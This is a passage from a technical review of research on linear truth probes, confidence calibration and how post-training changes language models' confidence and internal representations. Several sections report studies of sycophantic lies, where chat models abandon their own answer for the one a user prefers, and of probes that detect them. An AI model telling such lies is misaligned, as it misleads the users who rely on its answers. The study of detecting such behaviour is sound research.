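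Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, with a variance of 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Weighting each coordinate by its variance gives a cosine of (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83. The probes' weights differ only on a coordinate that barely varies, so they will rank most examples the same way. Real hidden states are an extreme case. Those in Ying and colleagues' data have 8,192 coordinates, but nearly all their variation lies in fewer than 100 directions.

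Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine between the two probes explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The reason is mathematical, as Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) show in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. Let *s* be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements in the new task, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If the scores follow bell curves and the groups are equally large, then

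AUROC = Φ(*s* / √2) and cos_Σ ≈ *s* / √(4 + *s*²).

The second formula holds when the new task's own probe separates its groups very well. Both quantities rise with *s* and level off at similar rates, so a plot of one against the other is nearly a straight line.

| *s* | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The relationship also holds for tasks unrelated to truth, such as guessing a writer's gender, where R² was again at least 0.93. The same was true for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. R² fell to 0.79 when the reference probe was a difference of means. The weighted cosine can't forecast transfer to an unlabelled task, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled data from that task, and someone with those labels could test the old probe directly. It is mainly useful for showing that a low ordinary cosine,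 like those of Azizian and colleagues, is weak evidence that two tasks have separate directions.

### Why failed transfer does not rule out a general direction

A probe learns whatever best separates its training data, which may not be what the tasks share. In another two-coordinate example, true statements in task A average (5, 1) and false ones (−5, −1), with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. In task B, the second coordinate behaves as before, but the first is unrelated to truth and has a standard deviation of 5. The best linear probe for A weights the coordinates 5 to 1. On B, noise from the first coordinate swamps the signal from the second, so *s* is 0.08 and AUROC is 0.52. A probe that used only the second coordinate would score 0.92 on both tasks, but training on A alone favors the first coordinate because it separates A's statements better.

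Ying and colleagues interpret their joint probe this way. But success on every task doesn't establish a shared direction either. Suppose truth lies along the first coordinate in one task and the second in another, and the unused coordinate stays nearly constant in each. The sum of the two directions then works for both tasks. Azizian and colleagues found that joint training did about as well as adding up the separately trained probes, as one would expect if the joint probe were such a sum.

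A sum of specialised directions can't fully explain the results for the five types of truth, because a probe trained on one type also worked on others it had never seen. Ying and colleagues also removed all linearly readable information about one type from the hidden states and retrained the probes. The retrained probes were still near-perfect on their own types but transferred to only some of the others, so smaller groups of types share some directions. For sycophancy, where transfer failed, the joint probe's success could well come from a sum. In steering experiments, most of the specialised directions made the model favour correct answers, but the general direction did not. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of the specialised ones.

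### Separating features, training data and test setting

New methods for improving transfer often change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change helped. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input under matched conditions across five models and seven benchmarks. The benchmarks contain short questions, yes-or-no questions and multiple-choice questions.

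On data like its training data, a linear probe on plain hidden states or attention patterns was hard to beat, and 128 to 256 labelled examples gave most of the benefit. Scores fell on a new benchmark of the same format and fell further on a new format, where plain hidden states lost much of their advantage. Compact summaries, such as the ten highest output probabilities or a measure of how spread out the hidden states are, transferred better. Larger probes generally transferred worse, presumably because they fitted quirks of the training benchmark.

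Probes trained on labels from a language-model judge were better than those trained on labels based on word overlap. Asking the models for a one-sentence explanation before the answer, rather than the answer alone, usually made correctness harder for probes to detect, even though the models were no less accurate.

Srey and colleagues then applied probes trained only on the benchmarks to single claims from long texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. On average, the probes did about as well as methods that need no training, including semantic entropy with five samples per query, and they needed only one pass. They were among the best methods for Qwen3-8B, but the untrained methods were often equal or better for Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. In some subjects the probes were close to chance. So far, they are useful mainly as a low-compute starting point when no labels exist for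 the new task.

### Four classes instead of two

The other approach changes what the probe has to predict. If short answers are usually right in the training data, a probe can learn to recognise short answers, and it will fail where short answers are not usually right. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, add the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers. The probe reads the hidden state at this word and predicts whether the word correctly describes the answer.

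| The model's answer | Added word | Does the word fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | yes |
| Right | False | no |
| Wrong | True | no |
| Wrong | False | yes |

The training data contain equal numbers of all four classes, so right and wrong answers are each paired with "yes" and "no" equally often. Neither the answer's length or style nor the added word can predict the label by itself, so the probe has to combine information about the answer with the word.

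Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on questions from HaluEval, a benchmark of whether models recognise invented answers, and PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects. They compared small neural networks trained on the four classes with similar networks trained in the usual way, on right and wrong answers without an added word. The last column of AUROC scores is for a linear probe trained on the four classes.

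| Model | Test data | Two classes, network | Four classes, network | Four classes, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| | HaluEval | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| | PopQA | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| | HaluEval | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| | PopQA | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| | HaluEval | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
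| | PopQA | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

For Gemma and Llama, probes trained on the usual labels did better on TriviaQA and worse on both new datasets, as one would expect if those labels had encouraged shortcuts. The exception was Qwen on PopQA, where the usual labels did slightly better, but a plain difference-of-means probe trained on the four classes scored highest, at 0.67. Models often asked for clarification when PopQA's questions were ambiguous. The grading counted these responses as wrong, which may have distorted the scores.

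The scheme doesn't remove shortcuts as completely as the balanced table suggests. A network can learn that the word fits if it is "True" after a short answer or "False" after a long one. This rule works whenever short answers tend to be right, regardless of what the language model knows. A linear probe can't combine the word with the answer's length in this way unless the language model has already done so, so the networks' lead over the linear probes could come partly from such rules. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also changed the labels and the token position together, and reading a state after the word "True" or "False" might help regardless of the labels. Training an ordinary right-or-wrong probe at that token would show how much the labels contribute.

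They also tested how much of the hidden state a probe needs to work on another task. For Gemma, the 16 main axes of variation kept about three quarters of the network's above-chance performance on HaluEval, but performance on PopQA was no longer significantly above chance. PopQA performance held up only with 256 axes or more. Compressing hidden states to a handful of axes, as Kazei did to avoid overfitting, can therefore seem harmless on familiar questions but remove information a probe needs for unfamiliar ones.

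## How post-training changes the confidence a model expresses

How much a probe can add depends on how well the model's own output already predicts correctness, and post-training changes that output. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the best-known early evidence, showed that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy and that the match was clearly worse after post-training. Outsiders couldn't look for the cause, because OpenAI kept the weights, the data and the training method private. Most later developers have not published such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports for nine recent models and model families, including Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. Researchers have therefore learned about the effect mainly by comparing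 the base and chat versions of open-weight models.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Next-token training penalises some kinds of miscalibration, even though nobody trains base models to be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives the example of a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. The model could reduce its training loss by lowering the probability of its favoured answer whenever its confidence is 70%, and a well-trained model should already have made such an easy improvement. But the adjustment has to start at the first token, so the model must be able to predict which answer it will give before it starts writing.

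This argument has been only partly proven formally, but it leads to testable predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, but not necessarily when they reason first, because they may not be able to predict which answer their reasoning will reach. Post-trained models need not be calibrated in either case. Experiments with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters fit these predictions. The researchers sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. Only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. A study that compares a base model answering directly with a chat model that reasons first will therefore mix two causes of miscalibration, post-training and reasoning.

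### Six models with and without the template

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues applied their three-way comparison, which separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat template, to six pairs of base and chat models. They gave the models MMLU questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to the letters A to D. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Base, plain text | Chat, plain text | Chat, template |
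|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 percentage points, and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with post-training and another 1.1 with the template. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, for example, went from 62.8% to 68.8% after post-training and to 69.1% with the template.

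Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the main cause, but their averages combine very different results from different model families. For Llama 3.1 8B, the template did almost as much harm as post-training (4.9 points against 5.1), and for the 70B version it did more harm than post-training. For Qwen3 4B, post-training added 19.7 points and the template only 0.2.

The paper describes scoring the probabilities of all four options, but these figures fit a score for the chosen answer alone. In its template, Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.416. At that accuracy, a model that was always certain would score 0.42 on its chosen answers and 0.21 over all four options. Gemma 3 4B's score nearly matches the first figure, so the model was evidently close to certain of every answer.

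Chat models were still less well calibrated than base models when asked for their confidence. The researchers put each of the four options to the model in turn and measured its confidence using P(True), a stated percentage or one of seven phrases. Average ECE for the base models was 0.10 with P(True), 0.39 with percentages and 0.34 with phrases. For chat models in their template, it was 0.29, 0.61 and 0.50. Stated percentages were poorly calibrated even before post-training. The template's effect was also less consistent in this experiment. With P(True), it improved calibration for Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen3 models.

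### The same answer in the user's turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether the chat models' confidence in an answer depends on whose turn it is in. They gave the models a question with an answer already filled in, either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message. The models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The table shows the difference in percentage points, averaged over the six open-weight models in every row but the last.

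| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 on MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use the term "ownership bias" for a model's greater confidence in an answer when it appears in the assistant's turn rather than the user's. Sycophancy would predict the opposite, since a model that deferred to users would be more confident in the user's answer. On multiple-choice questions, however, the researchers placed all four options in the assistant's turn, including wrong ones the model would not have chosen. The experiment therefore measures the effect of where an answer appears in the conversation, not of whether the model actually produced it. When the researchers asked for confidence as a percentage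 or a phrase, they also referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may account for part of the difference.

Moving the answer to the user's turn is an easy way to reduce overconfidence. It lowered average ECE from 0.29 to 0.19 for P(True) and from 0.50 to 0.24 for the phrases. But three of every four options were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every option would have improved calibration. The paper does not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the ranking of answers also improved.

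The model computes P(True) from the hidden state at the last position, so if the same answer gets a different P(True) in each turn, that hidden state must differ too. A probe trained on answers in the assistant's turn could pick up some of this difference and give a lower score to the same claim from a user. Its AUROC might stay high within each turn even if a threshold set in one turn failed in the other. Ying and colleagues, for instance, presented all five of their types of truth as assistant replies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured only outputs, so their study doesn't show whether probe scores shift between turns. A researcher could test this by putting every statement in both turns and comparing the probe's scores.

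### OLMo 2 after each stage of training

To find out which stage of post-training worsens calibration, Tan and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of successive OLMo 2 7B checkpoints on free-form answers to TriviaQA questions.

| Confidence measure | After SFT | After DPO | Final chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
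| Semantic entropy | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

Tan and colleagues report that every stage harmed calibration, and the first row supports this for token probabilities. SFT probably did the most harm. The base model's ECE was only 0.027 when it scored the final chat model's answers. If that is a fair guide to the base model's calibration, most of the rise to 0.212 had happened by the end of SFT.

In the other two rows, stated confidence and semantic entropy instead became better calibrated with each later stage, until all three measures had a similar ECE. Stated confidence probably improved in part because the model became better at following the instruction to give a probability. Whether DPO and reinforcement learning made OLMo 2 worse calibrated therefore depends on the measure.

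### Mapping chat states back to the base model

To fit BaseCal's linear map from chat states to base states, Tan and colleagues first have the chat model answer up to 10,000 questions. Both models then process the same questions and answers, and the researchers record their top-layer states just before each answer token. They fit a matrix *W* and a vector *b* that minimise the average of

|*W h*_chat + *b* − *h*_base|²,

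where *h*_chat and *h*_base are the two models' states at the same position. The fitting needs no information about which answers are right. For a new answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, the confidence is

*c* = (1/*T*) Σ_t softmax(*U*_base(*W h*_chat,t + *b*))[*y*_t],

where *U*_base is the base model's output matrix and the square brackets pick out the probability of the token the chat model wrote. The chat model still generates its answer from its original states, so the answer doesn't change. The table compares the resulting ECE with that of the chat model's own token probabilities and with a full run of the base model on the same answer. NQ is Natural Questions.

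| Chat model | Dataset | Own probabilities | Linear map | Full base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| | NQ | 0.453 | 0.249 | 0.246 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.139 | 0.112 |
| | NQ | 0.556 | 0.338 | 0.316 |
| OLMo 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| | NQ | 0.440 | 0.271 | 0.230 |

Across five datasets, the linear map cut average expected calibration error (ECE) by about 50%, and the full base model cut it by about 56%. Both were still badly overconfident on Natural Questions (NQ), so the base model is not always well calibrated, even though it is better calibrated than the chat model on average.

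Tan and colleagues infer that post-training does not entirely erase calibration information. That seems right, because once *W* and *b* are fixed, only the chat model's hidden state varies between answers. The hidden state must therefore still contain, in a simple form, the information that lets the map approximate the base model's probabilities.

The chat model's output may not have lost much information. Temperature scaling divides all the output scores by a single number, fitted on labelled answers, before the softmax. For Llama on TriviaQA, this gave an ECE of 0.023 and a Brier score of 0.170, slightly better than the map's 0.039 and 0.185. Post-training may have mostly made Llama's trivia probabilities too extreme, with little effect on how well they ranked the answers. On MMLU, the two methods had nearly equal ECE (0.031 and 0.034), but the map had a better Brier score (0.150, against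 0.202 for temperature scaling), which suggests that it also ranked the answers better. Tan and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would have tested this directly. The map has a clearer advantage on new data. For Llama, its ECE was about the same on datasets it had not trained on, while that of temperature scaling was 8.9 points higher.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) also divides a chat model's scores by one number, but chooses the number by matching a base model's probabilities on questions where both models pick the same answer. This reduced ECE on medical exam questions from 25.2% to 5.4% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with SFT and DPO. With Gemma 3 12B as the base model, it also reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. Gemma can't restore anything that GPT-4o's post-training removed, so that gain must come from the change of scale.

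### Why post-training raises confidence

Part of the explanation is that pre-training and reinforcement learning reward different probabilities. Imagine a group of questions the model can't tell apart, where answer A is right for 60% and answer B for 40%. Let *p* be the probability the model gives to A. Next-token training on the correct answers minimises

−0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 0.6, the calibrated value. A reward of 1 for each right answer has the average

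0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*,

which is highest at *p* = 1. The best policy under this reward is always to answer A, and the model's probability then stops reflecting the 40% chance of error.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that, without a term that encourages variety, the best policy for a question gives all its probability to a single correct response. That is too strong, since any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. But the reward does not favour keeping doubt, and a model that learns to be nearly certain on training problems can also be nearly certain on problems it gets wrong.

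Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Expected calibration error (ECE) can fall because accuracy improves, so they used a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The test set has only 30 problems, which the model attempted eight times each.

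Preference training can also cause overconfidence. If a reward model favors confident language, RLHF will train the chat model to use it. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on pairs of responses that differed only in whether the attached confidence score was high or low. All of the reward models tended to favor high confidence, though to different degrees. This bias explains stated confidence better than it explains token probabilities.

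The DPO loss for a pair of responses is

−log σ(β log(*r*_better / *r*_worse)),

where each *r* is a response's current probability divided by its probability before DPO, and β is a constant. If one response always wins, the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, and nothing ties the final probabilities to how often an answer is right. Xiao and colleagues, whose work Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise, call a related effect preference collapse. The model learns to neglect alternatives that might also be correct, so its probability piles up on the favoured answer.

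The way developers score models may add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores none. If wrong answers lost a point, the same guess would average −0.8. This explains why developers end up with models that guess, but it explains less about how much probability the models give their guesses.

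### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

SFT uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, so it should preserve calibration better than reinforcement learning or DPO if calibration depends on the training objective. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested this in *Know When You're Wrong* by training the chat version of Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. The data covered seven tasks and included versions in which the model judged whether its own answer was correct. The results are averaged over the seven tasks.

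| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT did much better than the other methods on both calibration and ranking. GRPO and DPO also lowered ECE, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy, and only DPO lowered AUROC. Their abstract nevertheless describes both methods as having "degraded confidence reliability". Alibaba had already trained the starting model with reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how the model became overconfident. It does show that SFT can correct overconfidence and that more reinforcement learning doesn't.

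The success of SFT here seems to conflict with OLMo 2, where SFT probably did most of the harm to calibration. The data may explain the difference. Xie and colleagues trained the model on the kinds of task they tested, including examples of when its answers were right and wrong. Ordinary chat data contain polished answers written by other people or models, whether or not the model in training knows the facts in them. The next-token loss calibrates a model to its training data, so training on ordinary chat data may make it sound sure of things it doesn't know.

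Reinforcement learning can avoid producing overconfidence if the reward includes calibration. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-8B state its confidence after each answer, and rewarded both correct answers and accurate confidence. Average ECE on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.435 to 0.128, while accuracy remained as high as with ordinary GRPO. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) derives confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved tokens, which training can adjust directly. This approach improved both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and code.

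Reinforcement learning is harder to use for calibration when a model starts out overconfident. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses before reinforcement learning. A reward for calibration lowered ECE, but the models mostly shifted between a few high values and did not learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones by confidence. The models had rarely sampled low values, so training had little chance to reward those values.

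Some miscalibration begins before post-training. The smallest base model that Villuri and colleagues tested answered YES to nearly everything, so a researcher who finds a biased chat model needs to test the base version before attributing the bias to post-training.

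## How post-training changes truth and uncertainty inside the network

Post-training could make a model overconfident by changing what its hidden states contain or how later layers turn those states into an answer. Tan and colleagues used a linear map to approximate a base model's probabilities from a chat model's hidden states, which suggests that much of the original information survives. Several studies have directly compared the hidden states of base and chat versions and found that the representation of plain facts changes little, while that of some other kinds of truth changes a good deal.

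### Where a fact affects the answer

Du and colleagues used patching, which they also call causal tracing, to find the hidden states through which a fact affects the answer. They copied one state at a time from the true statement "Paris is in France" into the false statement "Seattle is in France" and checked whether the answer moved towards TRUE.

Repeating this for every layer and token gives a grid of effects. Du and colleagues averaged these grids over many pairs of statements (238 for Llama 3.1 8B on cities), rescaled each model's grid from 0 to 1, and set values below 0.5 to zero. The remaining effects were at the city, the country and the last token. Both sentences name the same country, so copying the hidden state at the country can have an effect only because attention has already brought in information about the city.

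The grids for the base and chat versions of Llama were almost identical, with correlations between 0.981 and 0.998 on seven datasets. For the version with only supervised fine-tuning, the correlations with the base model were between 0.979 and 0.998. Mistral 7B gave similar results, except that one fine-tuned version's grid for negated Spanish translations had a correlation of −0.08 with the base model's. That version already answered TRUE to most of the false statements, so copying almost any state seemed to work.

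The correlations support a narrower claim than Du and colleagues' conclusion that post-training leaves facts stored in the same places. Most cells are zero in both grids, so a high correlation mainly means that the same few positions stand out. Any model that answers correctly has to carry information from the city to the last token. Rescaling each grid separately hides any change in the strength of the effects. The method also traces the route a fact takes through the hidden states, which may differ from where the weights store it.

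Hidden states copied ("patched") from the base model into the chat model almost always had the expected effect, while states copied the other way often did not. Du and colleagues infer that the chat model can still use the old representations of facts and has developed new ones that the base model can't use. But the failures could have a simpler cause. A later study of Gemma 2 2B found that the chat version's hidden states had larger magnitudes, and an unusually large state might disrupt the base model even if it represented the fact in the same way. Rescaling the states before copying them would test this.

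### The truth direction for simple facts

Du and colleagues computed a truth direction for each version as the difference between the mean hidden states of true and false statements. They trained it on five datasets and tested it on a sixth. The directions from the base and chat versions of Llama were very similar, and the base model's direction worked about as well on the chat model as the chat model's own.

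| Test statements | Base probe on base states | Chat probe on chat states | Base probe on chat states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Element symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

On the cities dataset, the base model's probe was 15 percentage points more accurate on the chat model's states than on the base model's own. The probe's direction is the same in both cases, so the states must have changed. The chat model's states may separate true from false better, or all the scores may have shifted. Du and colleagues define the probe without a constant *b* to set the cut-off, so a shift alone could change its accuracy. AUROC would distinguish these explanations.

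The base model's direction also changed the chat models' answers about as well as their own directions did. Du and colleagues added the direction to the hidden states in layers 8 to 12, or subtracted it, and measured the change in the gap between the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE as a fraction of the largest possible change. For example, if steering raises the gap from −0.8 to 0.7, it changes by 1.5 out of a possible 1.8, an effect of 0.83. In the chat version of Llama, the effects ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 with its own direction and from 0.66 to 0.90 with the base model's. On the same dataset, the two effects differed by at most 0.04 for the chat version of Llama and 0.02 for that of Mistral.

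This is good evidence that post-training preserved a usable truth direction in these two chat models, but weaker evidence about post-training in general, because Du and colleagues dropped the fine-tuned version of Mistral from this experiment after it performed no better than chance. The experiment also used only short factual statements in plain text, without the chat template, so it doesn't show whether the direction stays the same in a conversation.

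### Entropy neurons

If the truth direction stays the same but confidence rises, something closer to the output may have changed. One candidate is a small set of neurons called entropy neurons. Each of the thousands of neurons in a feed-forward step adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is. Most neurons in the last layer raise the scores of some tokens relative to others. An entropy neuron adds a large vector that affects every token's score nearly equally, so by itself it leaves the probabilities almost unchanged.

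An entropy neuron influences the output through normalisation. Before the final matrix computes the scores, the model divides the hidden state by its size. A large addition from the neuron makes the state bigger, so the division shrinks everything else in it. If the size doubles, the scores roughly halve. Halving scores of 2 for YES and 0 for NO lowers the probability of YES from 0.88 to 0.73 but leaves YES ahead. Raising the temperature has a similar effect.

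To find these neurons, Du and colleagues kept the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output vectors. For each one, they computed the cosine between its vector *v* and the row *u*ₜ of the output matrix for every token *t*, then took the variance over the vocabulary:

Var_t(*u*ₜ · *v* / (|*u*ₜ| |*v*|)).

The entropy neurons here are the ten neurons with the lowest variance. The base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B shared eight of the ten, and the base and fine-tuned versions shared all ten. The overlap was eight or nine for Mistral and nine for Llama 2 7B. The shared neurons also had almost the same combination of vector size and variance before and after post-training.

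Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. Their measurements rule out that post-training replaced these neurons or substantially changed the measured properties of their output vectors. But the neurons' effect also depends on how active they are, which the measurements don't cover. If post-training made the same neurons less active, hidden states would be smaller before normalisation, all scores would be larger, and the model would be more confident.

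Such a change of scale is plausible for Llama, because Tan and colleagues corrected most of its overconfidence on trivia by dividing its output scores by a single number. To test this directly, researchers could record the neurons' activity in the base and chat models on the same questions, then set the chat model's values to the base model's and see whether the chat model becomes less confident.

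### Lies that please the user

Ying and colleagues found a larger change when they tested sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer for the one an expert user prefers. They trained probes on other kinds of truth and measured how well these detected the lies. AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both the 8B and 70B Llama models, but 0.59 for the 8B chat version and 0.62 for the 70B chat version. The directions for sycophancy and for other kinds of truth were also less similar in the chat versions.

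This is compatible with the stable truth direction because Du and colleagues compared one kind of truth across two versions of a model, while Ying and colleagues compared two kinds of truth within each version. The direction for facts can stay the same while the direction for sycophancy moves away from it.

The size of the move can be estimated from the formulas that link AUROC to the weighted cosine between two probes. If the probe scores follow bell curves and sycophancy's own probe separates the groups well, the base model's AUROC of 0.74 corresponds to a weighted cosine of about 0.41, and the chat models' AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.62 correspond to about 0.16 and 0.21. For example, if the direction for facts is (1, 0) in both versions, and the direction for sycophancy is (0.41, 0.91) in the base model and (0.16, 0.99) in the chat model, a probe for facts will transfer perfectly between versions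 but detect fewer of the chat model's sycophantic lies.

Ying and colleagues showed that the directions for facts and sycophancy moved apart, but not which one moved. The sycophancy direction is more likely to have moved, because Du and colleagues found that the direction for facts had hardly moved in Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies tested. Training a sycophancy probe on the base model and testing it on the chat model would settle this.

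The finding is less robust in other models. The base versions of Qwen2.5 7B and 14B had an advantage only when Ying and colleagues used a much stronger penalty on large probe weights, so the result depends on how they fitted the probe. Testing lies on a base model is also difficult. If the chat model wrote the lies, the base model is processing lies it didn't write, and if the base model wrote its own, the two versions get different examples.

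Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. So far, the evidence is only that both changes accompany post-training. Even in base models, probes trained on other kinds of truth were poor at detecting sycophantic lies. In chat models, a probe trained on every kind of truth together still worked. Sycophantic lies therefore remained detectable after post-training, but it became more important to include examples of them in the probe's training data.

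### Better transfer between factual datasets

For factual statements, transfer seems better in chat models. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested probes on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their datasets cover city locations, the uses of medicines, and word definitions. Each contains true statements, false statements, and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which they label as neither true nor false.

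One paper argues that the usual probe should not treat false as the opposite of true, because a model may have no information either way. Its method trains separate probes for true, false and neither, and searches the whole sentence for informative tokens instead of assuming that the last token contains everything. Training first finds the highest-scoring tokens in each class, then uses only those that come late enough to settle whether the sentence is true. The resulting directions for true and false were not exact opposites. But the "neither" probe may partly detect unfamiliar names, which is easier than detecting missing knowledge about real places and medicines.

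Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. On datasets they had not been trained on, probes averaged 0.772 for chat models and 0.682 for base models, though Gemma 7B was an exception. Probes trained on city statements scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on new city statements in every model, so for these probes the chat models' advantage was in transfer to other datasets.

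However, the averages compare seven base models with nine chat models, rather than matched pairs. Two of the chat models have extra medical training that could help on the medicine dataset. The list also includes the base version of Llama 3 8B but the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the nine-point difference could therefore come from the selection of models.

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) studied a different property: whether the model was about to answer correctly. They trained linear probes on 16 datasets covering facts, common sense, science, mathematics and code. Even base models had directions that predicted correctness, but the directions for different datasets were usually almost perpendicular. A probe trained on one dataset often did little better than chance on the rest, although directions from the mathematics datasets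 also worked for one another.

Cohen and colleagues think that a base model learns several types of uncertainty and that instruction tuning brings them closer together. In their experiments, probes on the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B transferred better between datasets than probes on the base versions, and the best layer came earlier. They also report that instruction tuning made correctness easier to predict within each dataset.

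Their detailed results support that last claim for Llama only. Averaging their accuracy figures over the 16 datasets, with the best layer for each, gives 68.7% for base Llama and 72.5% for the chat version. More than half of this gain comes from two mathematics datasets. For Qwen, the average is 72.3% before instruction tuning and 72.0% after, and accuracy fell on nine of the 16 datasets. Average accuracy also fell, from 68.9% to 67.3%, for a version of Mistral trained to use a special "I don't know" token, although Cohen and colleagues describe this training as helpful too. They base their claims of improvement on curves averaged over datasets at each layer, so which version looks better depends on how one chooses the layer.

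Accuracy is also a poor way to compare versions that answer different shares of questions correctly. If a chat model gets 80% right and its base version 60%, always predicting "right" scores 80% on the chat model and 60% on the base model. Unless the researchers balance the test sets, the better model can look easier to read for this reason alone. AUROC avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers.

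### Features that seem new in the chat model

Probes can find only the properties a researcher has labelled. To look for changes without labels, researchers use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that processes both versions' hidden states together. It learns one list of features and gives each a direction in the base model, *d*_base, and another in the chat model, *d*_chat. A feature has the same activity *f* in both versions, and the two states are approximated by

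*h*_base ≈ Σ *f* *d*_base and *h*_chat ≈ Σ *f* *d*_chat,

where the sums run over all features and leave out a constant vector for each model. If *d*_base has zero length, the feature contributes nothing to the base model's approximation and appears to be new in the chat model.

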